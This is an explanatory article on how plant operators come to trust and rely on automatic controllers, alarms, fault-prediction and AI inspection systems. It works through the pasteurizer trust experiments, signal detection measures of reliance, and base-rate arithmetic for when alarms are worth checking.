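# Operator trust in automated and data-driven plant systems, and how visible data affects reliance on them

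## What does it mean to trust a plant system, and to rely on it?

Operator trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or inspects the output of plant equipment, from a machinist to the staff of a control room. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with one another. Researchers have since studied when operators rely on automated systems, when they refuse to, and whether they choose correctly. The question has widened as plants have added systems that record production, because those systems also record the operators.

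Take a paper mill. In one shift, an operator on the paper machine might deal with all of these:

- Automatic control holds the moisture of the sheet at a target by adjusting the steam to the drying cylinders. The operator has to believe that it will cope, and mostly has to do nothing.
- Alarms sound when a reading, such as the temperature of a bearing, crosses a limit. The operator has to believe that something is wrong, often before seeing any sign of it, and go and deal with it.
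- Fault-prediction software turns vibration data into a warning that a roll will probably fail within two weeks. Acting on the warning means stopping a machine that seems to run perfectly well.
- An AI inspection system uses cameras to flag holes and spots in the sheet. The operator scraps the flagged paper, or looks at it and overrules the flag.
- A production monitoring system records machine state, speed, output and stoppages, usually in real time. It rarely recommends anything. The operator has to believe that the numbers are accurate, and often has to type in the reason for each stop.

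Doing nothing means different things across this list. An operator who sits still is relying on the moisture controller and ignoring the fault prediction.

AI is now used in several of these jobs. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* lists fault prediction, quality control and process optimization among AI's uses, and raises the concern that people will either resist opaque systems or rely on them too much.

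### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Much of the research starts from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a machine. Trust requires uncertainty, so an operator who can check a gauge against another one beside it does not need to trust it.

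Reliance is what the operator does, whether that is leaving a system in control, following its advice or using its data. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, defines reliance as not interfering with the automation, and calls accepting a recommendation or responding to an alert "compliance". This distinction matters mostly for alarms.

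Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of a useful system "disuse". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collects newer definitions that judge reliance case by case. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

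Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people working with it. Abuse can push operators into misuse or disuse, so operators may not be solely to blame for either.

Judging reliance by how each case turned out is also a little harsh. An operator who follows predictions that are right 95 times in 100, with no way to spot the wrong ones, has made a sensible choice even in the five cases where the prediction is wrong. The case-by-case labels are useful for tallying many decisions but poorly suited to judging any single one.

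The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between the level of trust and the system's real capability, and add two other measures. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment. Suppose the mill's moisture controller is excellent in steady running but poor for ten minutes after the mill changes to a heavier grade of paper. An operator who trusts it "about 90%" at all times may be right on average, but trusts it too little in steady running and too much in those ten minutes.

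### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into three, following earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray.

Performance is what the system does and has done. The moisture controller has kept the sheet within limits on every reel this week, so the operator expects it to do so on the next one.

Process is how the system works. An operator who knows that the controller adjusts steam using readings from a scanner at the end of the machine understands why it lags behind a grade change, and doubts it when the scanner window is dirty. An operator who knew only that the controller had a good record would not know to doubt it then.

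Purpose covers what engineers designed the system to do and whether the plant uses it for that. If they designed the vibration software for steady speeds, its warnings during a start-up deserve less weight.

Trust based on several of these grounds tends to be more robust than trust based on one. Operators also use each ground to make guesses about the others, and trust suffers when they conflict. Feelings also affect trust. Lee and See quote an operator from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 field studies who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of its fire, and who felt "uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells" after computers arrived. The discomfort was reasonable, because the operator had lost an independent way of checking the process.

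Purpose is the hardest basis of trust to apply to machines, because machines have no intentions. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, acknowledge the objection that people merely rely on objects, and feel betrayed only where they have trusted. They reply that users often treat machines as if they had intentions. Lee and See reply that automation reflects the intentions of its designers. In a mill, it can also reflect the intentions of whoever bought it. An operator may think the production monitoring system is accurate and still distrust it, suspecting that management installed it to rank the crews.

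### Why operators rely on systems they distrust, and the reverse

According to Lee and See, operators' beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and trust shapes their intention to use it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. After a break in the sheet, an operator may trust the moisture controller but have no time to set it up again, or may find it easier to trim the steam by hand for a few minutes. An experienced operator may trust the controller but trust her own skill more, and so do the work by hand. Operators may also rely on a system they don't fully trust. An operator with four alarms sounding may accept the inspection camera's flags, even though he thinks half of them are wrong, because he has no attention to spare for checking them.

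If the shift manager requires crews to leave the controller in automatic, the log will show complete reliance whether or not they trust it. Raees and Papangelis note more generally that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector (2026)* claims that plant operators and maintenance technicians will turn software off the first time it produces a false output they cannot explain. Some surely would, but others are not allowed to and have to show their distrust in some other way.

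Research supports treating trust and reliance as separate ideas. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both, using "dependence" to mean reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted the automation more did not consistently rely on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show how closely one person's trust and reliance move together over time, which researchers have studied with simulated pasteurizers. But it is low enough that a questionnaire score can't be treated as a record of behavior. The research is also limited by its setting. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers on calibrating trust and found no field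 studies.

### Telling good advice from bad

Operators should rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so the aim is neither high trust nor heavy reliance. A simple count of correct decisions is a poor measure of whether they can do this.

Suppose the mill's fault-prediction aid gives 100 recommendations, and 90 of them are right. Three operators each judge all 100. A decision is correct if the operator accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

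| Operator | Right ones accepted (of 90) | Wrong ones accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 8 | 90 | 1.17 | −1.43 |
| B | 75 | 1 | 84 | 2.25 | +0.16 |
| C | 86 | 2 | 94 | 2.54 | −0.43 |

Operator A made 90 correct decisions, the same number as someone would have made by accepting all 100 recommendations without reading them. A looks better than B, but A rejected two good recommendations as well as two bad ones, so the errors offset the gains.

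The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a way of analyzing how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Bias is the general tendency to accept, whatever the quality of the advice. If H is the share of right recommendations accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

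where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a lean toward accepting.

B is much better than A at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but scores lower because B turns down 15 good ones. With the same sensitivity and a greater readiness to accept, B could reach about 94 correct decisions under this model. A could not gain in the same way, because at A's sensitivity even the best possible readiness to accept yields only about 90. B therefore needs to learn that the aid is usually right, while A needs some way to spot the cases where it is wrong. C is already fairly good at both accepting good recommendations and spotting bad ones.

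The count also gives all errors equal weight, although in a plant they are seldom equally serious. If wrongly accepting a recommendation does twice as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, B's errors over the year do less total harm than A's. If it does more than eleven times as much, B's errors do less total harm than C's. Caution that looks like under-reliance in the table may be the right policy for a pressure vessel.

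*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* formalizes the same separation. It compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task and divides their shortfall into two parts. One is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other is the loss from failing to tell when they should follow it.

An experiment on used-car prices shows why the split is needed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately. They accepted right advice more often than the other participants (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Put into the formula above, those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.3 in both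 groups. The extra information made people accept advice more often, as A does, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points, too little for the experiment to confirm, and it could rise only because the AI was right 75% of the time.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a different tendency but a similar weakness. Like B, people were reluctant to follow the AI, but they lacked B's ability to tell good advice from bad. The study analyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

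None of these people were running a plant, and an experienced operator may have cues that someone unfamiliar with used cars lacks. Whether the operator can use those cues depends partly on design. In *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, one precondition is that people can notice the relevant cues, which a poor interface or too little time can prevent.

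### Three meanings of transparency

People in plants use "transparency" for at least three different things.

System transparency means showing operators what a system is doing, why it is doing it, and what its limits are. On the paper machine, a display might show the controller's current target and the reading that triggered its last steam change. With AI, transparency often takes the form of an explanation of why the system gave a particular output. For example, the system might highlight the area of the camera image that led to the output. An AI system that gives an output without an explanation is a black box.

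Data access means who can see the production and machine records. The crew may see the same stoppage history as the mill manager, or only the current speed.

Worker visibility is how far managers and colleagues can see an operator's actions and results.

These forms of visible data differ in who learns something and what they learn about, so we have no reason to expect them to have the same effects. A highlighted image might help an inspector catch a false flag. Access to the stoppage history might let a crew correct an error in it or argue for a repair. Showing the crew's own stoppages to the manager changes what the crew stands to lose, and so may change how they work and what they write down. Researchers cannot predict that last effect from an experiment on image highlights, or determine from a study of watched workers whether highlights help.

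A single installation can both give workers data and expose them to observation, as when a large screen above the machine shows a crew's output by shift. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0 (2026)*, a survey of worker sensing, describes a more troubling combination, in which a system monitors workers' bodies and adjusts their tasks without making clear how. The survey warns of serious distrust of the institution, over job security and privacy. Calling this arrangement "more transparent" or "less transparent" would hide the problem, which is that workers are highly visible to a system whose workings they cannot see.

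The usual idea of reliance also fits production monitoring poorly. Parasuraman and Riley define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, but the operator on the paper machine usually can't switch the monitoring system on or off. Relying on it means using its numbers, for instance to decide when to change a worn felt, and questioning them when a faulty sensor has counted a stopped machine as running. It also means entering truthful data. An operator who distrusts the system can fill in every field on time but choose "sheet break" for every stop because nobody questions that code. The operator then appears to be using the system fully, while the planner who schedules maintenance from those codes and the engineer who trains fault-prediction software on them rely on inaccurate records.

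## How does trust in automatic control form, fall and recover?

Trust in a controller changes as people work with it, so a questionnaire at the end of a job misses most of the changes. To track them, researchers have to watch the same people run the same equipment many times, make it fail at known times, and ask after each run how much they trust it. Few plants would allow this, so much of the research since the late 1980s has used a simulated plant that pasteurizes milk, heating it enough to kill harmful bacteria.

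### The milk plant

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a rebuilt version of the simulator. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. A valve then directs the milk according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat, colder milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The participant tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run dry, which would shut the plant down.

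To run the pump by hand, participants type in a flow rate, watch the result and type in another. In automatic mode, the pump adjusts its own rate to match the milk coming in. Participants can switch freely between the two, so the simulator records reliance directly as the share of time the pump spends in automatic.

The experimenters introduce faults by making the pump deliver the wrong flow. In some experiments they also falsify the flow reading on the screen, which makes a working pump look faulty.

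### How a fault affects trust

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early and influential experiment with the plant in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes its design. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which could run manually or automatically. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one fault lasted a single trial and the other affected every trial on another day.

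Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on the pasteurizer, found that a fault's effects on trust lasted several trials. When the fault continued, trust fell to its lowest point and then began to rise again, though not to its old level, as Jieun Lee recounts. Even while the pump is still broken, a participant who has learned how it behaves can allow for the fault.

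Lee and Moray summarized the pattern in an equation. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give it with its fitted coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

where t is the current trial and t−1 the one before.

T is trust, from 1 to 10. The first term carries 57% of the last trial's trust into the current one.

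F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. A fault of size 4 lowers trust by almost three points in the trial where it happens.

P is performance, as a percentage of the best possible result. It measures the participant and the automation together, so a participant's own mistakes can lower their trust in the automation. A fall of 30 percentage points in P lowers trust by nearly two points.

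The two remaining terms correct for how much of the last trial's damage to trust carries into this one, which is why a fault in the last trial appears to raise trust now. Past trust alone would carry forward 57% of the damage from a fault. The correction offsets 40% of the original damage, leaving 17%. For damage from poor performance, it offsets only 21%, leaving 36%. The remaining damage then shrinks by 43% in each further trial.

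Suppose performance has been steady at 80%, which puts trust at 9.1, and then a fault of size 4 cuts performance to 50%. In the first case below, the fault lasts one trial and performance returns to 80% immediately. In the second, the fault stays, but the participant learns to work around it, so performance climbs to 60%, 70% and then 80%.

| Trial | Trust, one-trial fault | Trust, continuing fault |
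|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault begins | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 later | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| 2 later | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 later | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 later | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| 5 later | 9.0 | 4.8 |

After the one-trial fault, a single good trial restores about three-quarters of the lost trust, and the rest takes several more. If operators judged the pump only on its latest trial, their trust would return to 9.1 immediately. Trials lasted about six minutes, so trust lost in one trial takes about half an hour to recover. With the continuing fault, trust reaches its lowest point one trial later and then rises as performance improves, but it levels off at about 5 because the pump is still faulty.

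The equation describes a small set of data and makes little sense outside it. If performance held at 95%, for example, trust would settle above 10, the top of the scale. Lee and Moray found that including earlier trials did not improve the fit.

### Why recovery can take longer than the equation predicts

The equation treats improvements and declines in performance alike, so a rise of ten points adds as much trust as a fall of ten points removes. Later evidence suggests that people don't weigh the two equally. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with help from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

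How much trust changed also depended on things that reveal little about the aid. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and right advice raised it more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. In a paper mill, a crew might forgive a bad recommendation that they happened to catch, but distrust the system for months if the same recommendation broke the sheet. Both cases are equally good evidence about the software, so trust that depends on the damage will be badly calibrated.

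Operators also need evidence that automation works before they trust it again, and those who have switched to manual may not get any. Raeth and Reising quote the researcher Victor Riley, who suggested that pilots turn automation off quickly when it fails and back on more slowly when it recovers, at least where they can do the job themselves. If a mill repairs its moisture controller on Monday but the crew keeps trimming the steam by hand, by Friday the crew will still not have seen the controller work. Participants in the simulator came back for another trial every few minutes, which probably made recovery look easier than it is in a plant.

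### Trust against self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray turned to the choice between manual and automatic control. They found that it followed the gap between a person's trust in the automation and confidence in doing the job by hand. Their equation, which Raeth and Reising also reproduce, has this form:

A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a₁ [T(t) − S(t)] + a₂ B + noise

A is the share of the work the person leaves to automatic control, T is trust, S is self-confidence, and B is the person's general bias for or against automation. The other letters are weights. The first term represents habit. Someone who has been running the pump by hand tends to continue for a while even after their trust exceeds their self-confidence.

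Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the moisture controller at 6 out of 10. One rates her own skill with the steam valve at 8, and the other rates his at 4. She will tend to work by hand and he will tend to leave the controller on, although they trust it equally. This may partly explain why Patton and Wickens found such a low correlation between trust and reliance across different people.

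The example also shows that calibrated trust does not ensure appropriate reliance. If the first operator's real skill with the steam valve is a 5, she will rely too little on the controller even though her opinion of it is right. More information about the controller would help her little. She needs to see how her moisture readings compare with the controller's.

In John Lee's dissertation, a model of this kind accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in people's use of the three automatic controllers. The fit is impressive, but part of it probably comes from the habit term, since people who rarely switch are easy to predict from their last choice. In a further experiment with different faults, the results were similar, and the individual biases matched people's general attitudes toward automation.

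More recent support is weaker. Jieun Lee asked engineering students to rate their trust and self-confidence, and analyzed the results of ten students, who each ran nine versions of the plant. They kept the pump in automatic 31% of the time when trust was higher than self-confidence and 25% of the time when it was lower. This difference is in the expected direction but small, and it may reflect differences between individuals, since the same ten students supplied all 90 runs. Trust and self-confidence also tended to rise together as the students learned the plant, so the gap between them could stay much the same.

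### Faults that do no harm

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray used the plant to study what people judge when they say they trust a machine. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), they report that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, including faults that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

This reaction is reasonable, because a flow reading that jumps around without any loss of milk may well mislead someone later. But it goes too far if a crew stops using a good controller because a display flickers.

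Muir and Moray also found that distrust of one function of a component reduced trust in that component's other functions, but did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. In the mill, a crew that sees a scanner misread moisture might also distrust its thickness readings, but still trust the vibration software on the rolls. An engineer would make roughly the same judgment, since the moisture and thickness readings share hardware.

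People used the automation they trusted and watched it less, and John Lee similarly found that people checked untrusted automation more often. Watching a good system less is efficient, but it becomes dangerous when people stop checking it after years of reliable service.

Jieun Lee repeated the 1996 experiment twice at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, first with twelve male students and then with twelve engineering students, half of them women. Some participants let the vat run dry, which left nine people to analyze in the first experiment and ten in the second. Each participant ran nine plants, one for every combination of pump and display, each of which could be accurate, 10% too high, or randomly off.

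| Finding from 1996 | First replication | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|
| Pump errors and display errors both lower trust | Only display errors did | Only display errors did |
| Harmless faults lower trust | Yes | Yes |
| Competence is the main basis of trust | No, "responsibility" in 8 of 9 plants | No, "responsibility" in 7 of 9 plants |
| People use automation they trust | Weakly (r = 0.31) | No clear link (r = 0.09) |
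| Distrust spreads within a component | No sign of it | Yes |
| Distrust stays out of other components | No test | No test |
| People watch trusted automation less | No test | No test |

The finding that harmless faults lower trust held up best. In both replications, a randomly wrong display lowered average trust from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale without measurably lowering the plant's score. A pump that consistently delivered 10% too much did lower the engineering students' score, but its effect on their trust was too small for the experiment to confirm. Their trust seems to have followed how the screen looked more closely than how much milk they produced. But with only ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the pump errors on trust.

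The disagreement about competence may not mean much, because participants rated competence and responsibility very similarly. "Competence" here meant how well the pump performed its function, and "responsibility" meant how well it did the task it was designed to do in the system.

The weak link between trust and use is harder to dismiss, because the 1996 experiments found a strong one. The time spent in automatic also changed. Participants in the original spent about 12% of their time in automatic, those in the first replication 64%, and the engineering students 27%.

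### Does trust begin with faith?

Muir and Moray's best-known claim is about the order in which trust develops. It started from a theory that couples and friends first find each other predictable, then judge each other dependable, and finally have faith in each other. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order.

The questionnaire covered each stage: whether participants could predict the pump's behavior from moment to moment (predictability), whether they could count on it to do its job (dependability), and whether it would cope with other conditions in the future (faith). Muir and Moray then looked at which answer best predicted overall trust at different points in a participant's experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the expected order. A plausible reason is that people who have just started using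 a pump have seen too little of it to judge whether it is predictable, so they have to rely on a general belief that it will work.

Later researchers built on the result, but attempts to replicate it failed. In Jieun Lee's first attempt, dependability was the best predictor at all four points she examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. Among the engineering students, dependability was the best predictor at three of the four points, and faith was the best at the end of training. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which dependability came first and predictability and faith mattered later. These results are not fully independent, because Jieun Lee co-wrote the paper and her thesis draws on its analysis of the engineering students.

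Jieun Lee suggests that people who grew up with automation start with a different level of trust in it than people did in the 1980s. That is possible, but the studies also differ in country and in some plant settings, and their samples are tiny. By her account, the original result came from six students.

Dependability may predict trust so well because many people would hear the questions used to measure them as the same question. One asks how far you can count on the pump to do its job, and the other asks how far you trust the pump. In the first replication, answers to one explained between 86% and 92% of the variation in answers to the other. So the replications give good reason to drop the faith-first sequence, but they are weak evidence that dependability is a separate stage that trust has to pass through.

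### Trusting a machine and trusting a colleague

Muir borrowed her theory from human relationships, so it matters whether people hand over work to machines and to colleagues in the same way. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested this in two simulated process control experiments, reported in *The dynamics of trust* (2000). Participants could give tasks either to automation or, in an equivalent situation, to a human partner. Trust influenced the choice in both cases, but less strongly with a human partner.

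In the second experiment, participants' decisions to hand work to a partner depended on how trustworthy they thought the partner would consider them, but only when the partner was a person. An operator might keep a job to avoid looking lazy, or hand it over to avoid looking controlling, but would have neither worry with a pump. Theories of human trust therefore cover nearly everything that matters for trust in a pump, but they may include things that don't apply to it.

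### Newer models

Recent models, like the 1992 equation, treat trust as depending on earlier trust and on what the system has just done. They relax the equation's other assumptions. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) switches between several linear equations, which allows trust to fall faster than it rises. It also fits separate coefficients for each supervisor.

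*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also considers what the robot communicates after a failure. It compares an apology, a promise to do better, a short explanation, a long explanation and a denial. In the 1992 equation, trust could recover only if the system ran better. Communication could clearly speed up recovery, but that is an improvement only if the message is accurate. If an apology restores trust and the robot then fails on the next delivery, the apology has made the user's trust less well calibrated.

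Both models need a measure of how much a person trusts the system at a given moment, but people are unlikely to want to fill in a form every few minutes. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) tries to estimate trust during industrial work from how the person and the robot move, so that the robot can adapt. A person might also keep away from a robot for reasons other than distrust, such as a sore shoulder, so a plant would need to check these estimates against what people report.

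Dekarske and colleagues studied how experience with one automated system affects trust in the next. Eighty people searched a screen for hidden objects alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what they found. When good and bad agents alternated quickly, a model that included earlier trials fitted the trust ratings better than one based only on the current agent. Some of the trust or distrust apparently carried over. This is slightly at odds with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust does not spread to other systems, but these agents differed only in color and search pattern, while a pump and a valve are plainly different.

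### From students to experienced operators

Nearly all of these participants were students or other young adults who learned an unfamiliar task within hours or days, and nobody got hurt or lost a customer when they failed. Most of the twelve students in Jieun Lee's first replication noticed that something was wrong but could not tell whether the fault was in the pump or the display. An experienced operator could often tell by listening to the pump or checking the level in the vat, and would then know which of the two to stop trusting.

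Experience may also change how much one fault affects trust. When Raeth and Reising adapted the 1992 equation to fighter pilots, they assumed that experienced pilots would take more of the system's history into account. In their simulation of a mission with seven failures, the experienced pilot lost less trust at each failure but took about 17 minutes longer to return to 90% of maximum trust. No pilots took part, so this only shows what follows from the assumption. The assumption is reasonable, though, because a veteran operator may still trust a controller after one bad night in ten good years, and may still distrust it if one good week follows a bad year.

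A little evidence comes from real work. Jieun Lee cites a study by Balfe and colleagues, which found that predictability was an important part of professional rail operators' trust in the automation they used. The students in Lee's own study gave predictability less weight, perhaps because surprises had no consequences for them.

In plants, too, visible faults probably reduce trust quickly, and operators probably weigh the machine against their own skill. But the speeds at which trust fell and recovered in the experiments probably don't carry over. Participants in the 1992 experiment met their second fault 14 trials after the first, while a paper machine's controller might fail once in the spring and again in the autumn. None of the pasteurizer experiments ran long enough to show how much of a crew's trust would return in that time.

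## When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

Operators can continuously monitor a controller's results, such as the moisture of the sheet or the level in the vat. An alarm is harder to judge because they often have to go and check whether it is true, and they may have something more urgent to do. Whether it is reasonable to ignore an alarm depends on how likely it is to be true and how much time and effort checking it would take away from other work.

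### Where the threshold goes

Most alarms and fault predictions compare a number with a limit. The vibration software on a paper machine, for example, might give each bearing a score and raise a warning when the score passes the limit. Worn bearings usually vibrate more than healthy ones, but some healthy bearings vibrate a lot and some worn ones run quietly. Lowering the limit therefore catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Designers tend to set limits low because missing a real fault usually does more harm than raising a false alarm (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014, *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*).

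Suppose the software makes 10,000 checks on bearings, and the bearing is faulty in 1% of them. The software catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy bearings.

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are true. The detector is good, but healthy bearings are 99 times as common as faulty ones, so false alarms on even a small share of them outnumber the true alarms.

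Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any detector:

P(fault | alarm) = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

Here p is the base rate (the share of checks with a fault), h is the share of faults the detector catches, and f is the share of healthy cases it wrongly flags. With these numbers, the chance that an alarm indicates a real fault is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%.

The absence of an alarm is far more reliable than an alarm, and is wrong in only 5 of 9,410 cases, or about one in 1,900. An operator who doubts every alarm from this software but relaxes when there is none is therefore interpreting it correctly in both cases, though this may seem inconsistent.

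To make the alarms more believable, engineers would need to reduce the false ones. Catching every fault would raise the share of true alarms only from 16% to 17%, while cutting false flags from 5% to 0.5% of healthy bearings would raise it to about 66%. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false flags, but the software would also miss more faults. If the scores of healthy and faulty bearings follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only 0.5% of healthy bearings would catch 76 of the 100 faults instead of 95, and about 61% of alarms would be true. To reduce false flags this far and still catch 95 faults, the mill would need a better detector, perhaps with a second sensor.

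The base rate of faults matters just as much. If a bad batch of bearings raises it to 5%, half of the same software's alarms are true, but if careful maintenance lowers it to 0.2%, fewer than 4% of them are true. Two crews with identical software could therefore have good reason to treat its alarms differently, and the crew with the better-maintained machine would see a larger share of false alarms.

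### When a doubtful alarm is worth checking

A 16% chance of a fault is low, but it can still justify a look. Suppose it takes half an hour to check a bearing, and ignoring a real fault costs eight hours more than dealing with it early. Ignoring the alarm then costs 0.16 × 8 hours on average, or about 1.3 hours, so checking is cheaper. In general, a check is worthwhile when

P(fault | alarm) > cost of a check / cost of an ignored fault.

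If a check takes half an hour and a missed fault loses eight hours, an alarm is worth checking only when the chance that it is true exceeds 0.5/8, or about 6%. Checking all 590 alarms would take 295 hours, while ignoring them all would lose 760 hours. On the well-maintained machine, fewer than 4% of alarms are true, so ignoring them loses less time than checking them. Neither machine is worth checking when no alarm sounds, because missed faults lose an average of only about 15 seconds each time the alarm stays silent.

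The operator could also stop the machine immediately, without checking. If a needless stop costs four hours, the average losses are:

| Chance the alarm is true | Ignore it | Check it | Stop immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.3 hours | 0.5 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16% | 1.3 hours | 0.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 50% | 4.0 hours | 0.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 95% | 7.6 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.2 hours |

If nobody can check the 16% alarm, the operator should ignore it, because stopping for it costs more than ignoring it. The same alarm can be worth pursuing in a plant where somebody can check it.

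These calculations assume that a check always finds the fault and that the operator has half an hour to spare. They also count only lost production. If an ignored fault could injure someone, the cutoff falls so far that almost any alarm is worth checking.

### Crying wolf

People who experience many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarizes two experiments from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most of their participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching, and only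 about 10% responded to all alarms or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true works badly for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. An operator who responds to a random 30% of them will be right 58% of the time, while one who ignores them all will be right 70% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best policy is to ignore every alarm when fewer than half are true and respond to every alarm when more than half are.

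Manzey and colleagues tested how people deal with this in four experiments with 256 students. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product. A green light meant a container was fine. A red light meant it probably wasn't, and the participant could send it for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to do subtractions to order chemicals. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so missing a bad container lost them as many points as reworking a good one.

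In all five groups, the inspection system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The experimenters changed only the share of containers that were bad, from 5% to 81%, which varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. Participants practiced on 100 containers with feedback and then learned the system's actual record.

In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 people responded to nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 people ignored at least 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and three responded to nearly all. Those who mixed their responses tended to respond more often than they would have if they had matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. In the group where 30% of alarms were true, they responded to 47%,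 which would make them right only about half the time if they chose alarms at random.

The people who ignored the alarms therefore made the better choice, at least under these rules. They also had more time for their other work, and the groups with mostly false alarms completed more orders. In a real plant, a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the same behavior could be a serious mistake.

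### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open a heat image that always showed whether the container was bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. In the third experiment, a check took two readings and about 14 seconds. The fourth experiment added a third task to the setup of the second.

| Experiment | Participants | Checking an alarm | Main response when 10% of alarms were true | Main response when 90% were true |
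|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Ignore | Rework immediately |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Rework immediately |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Rework immediately |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task | Ignore | Rework immediately |

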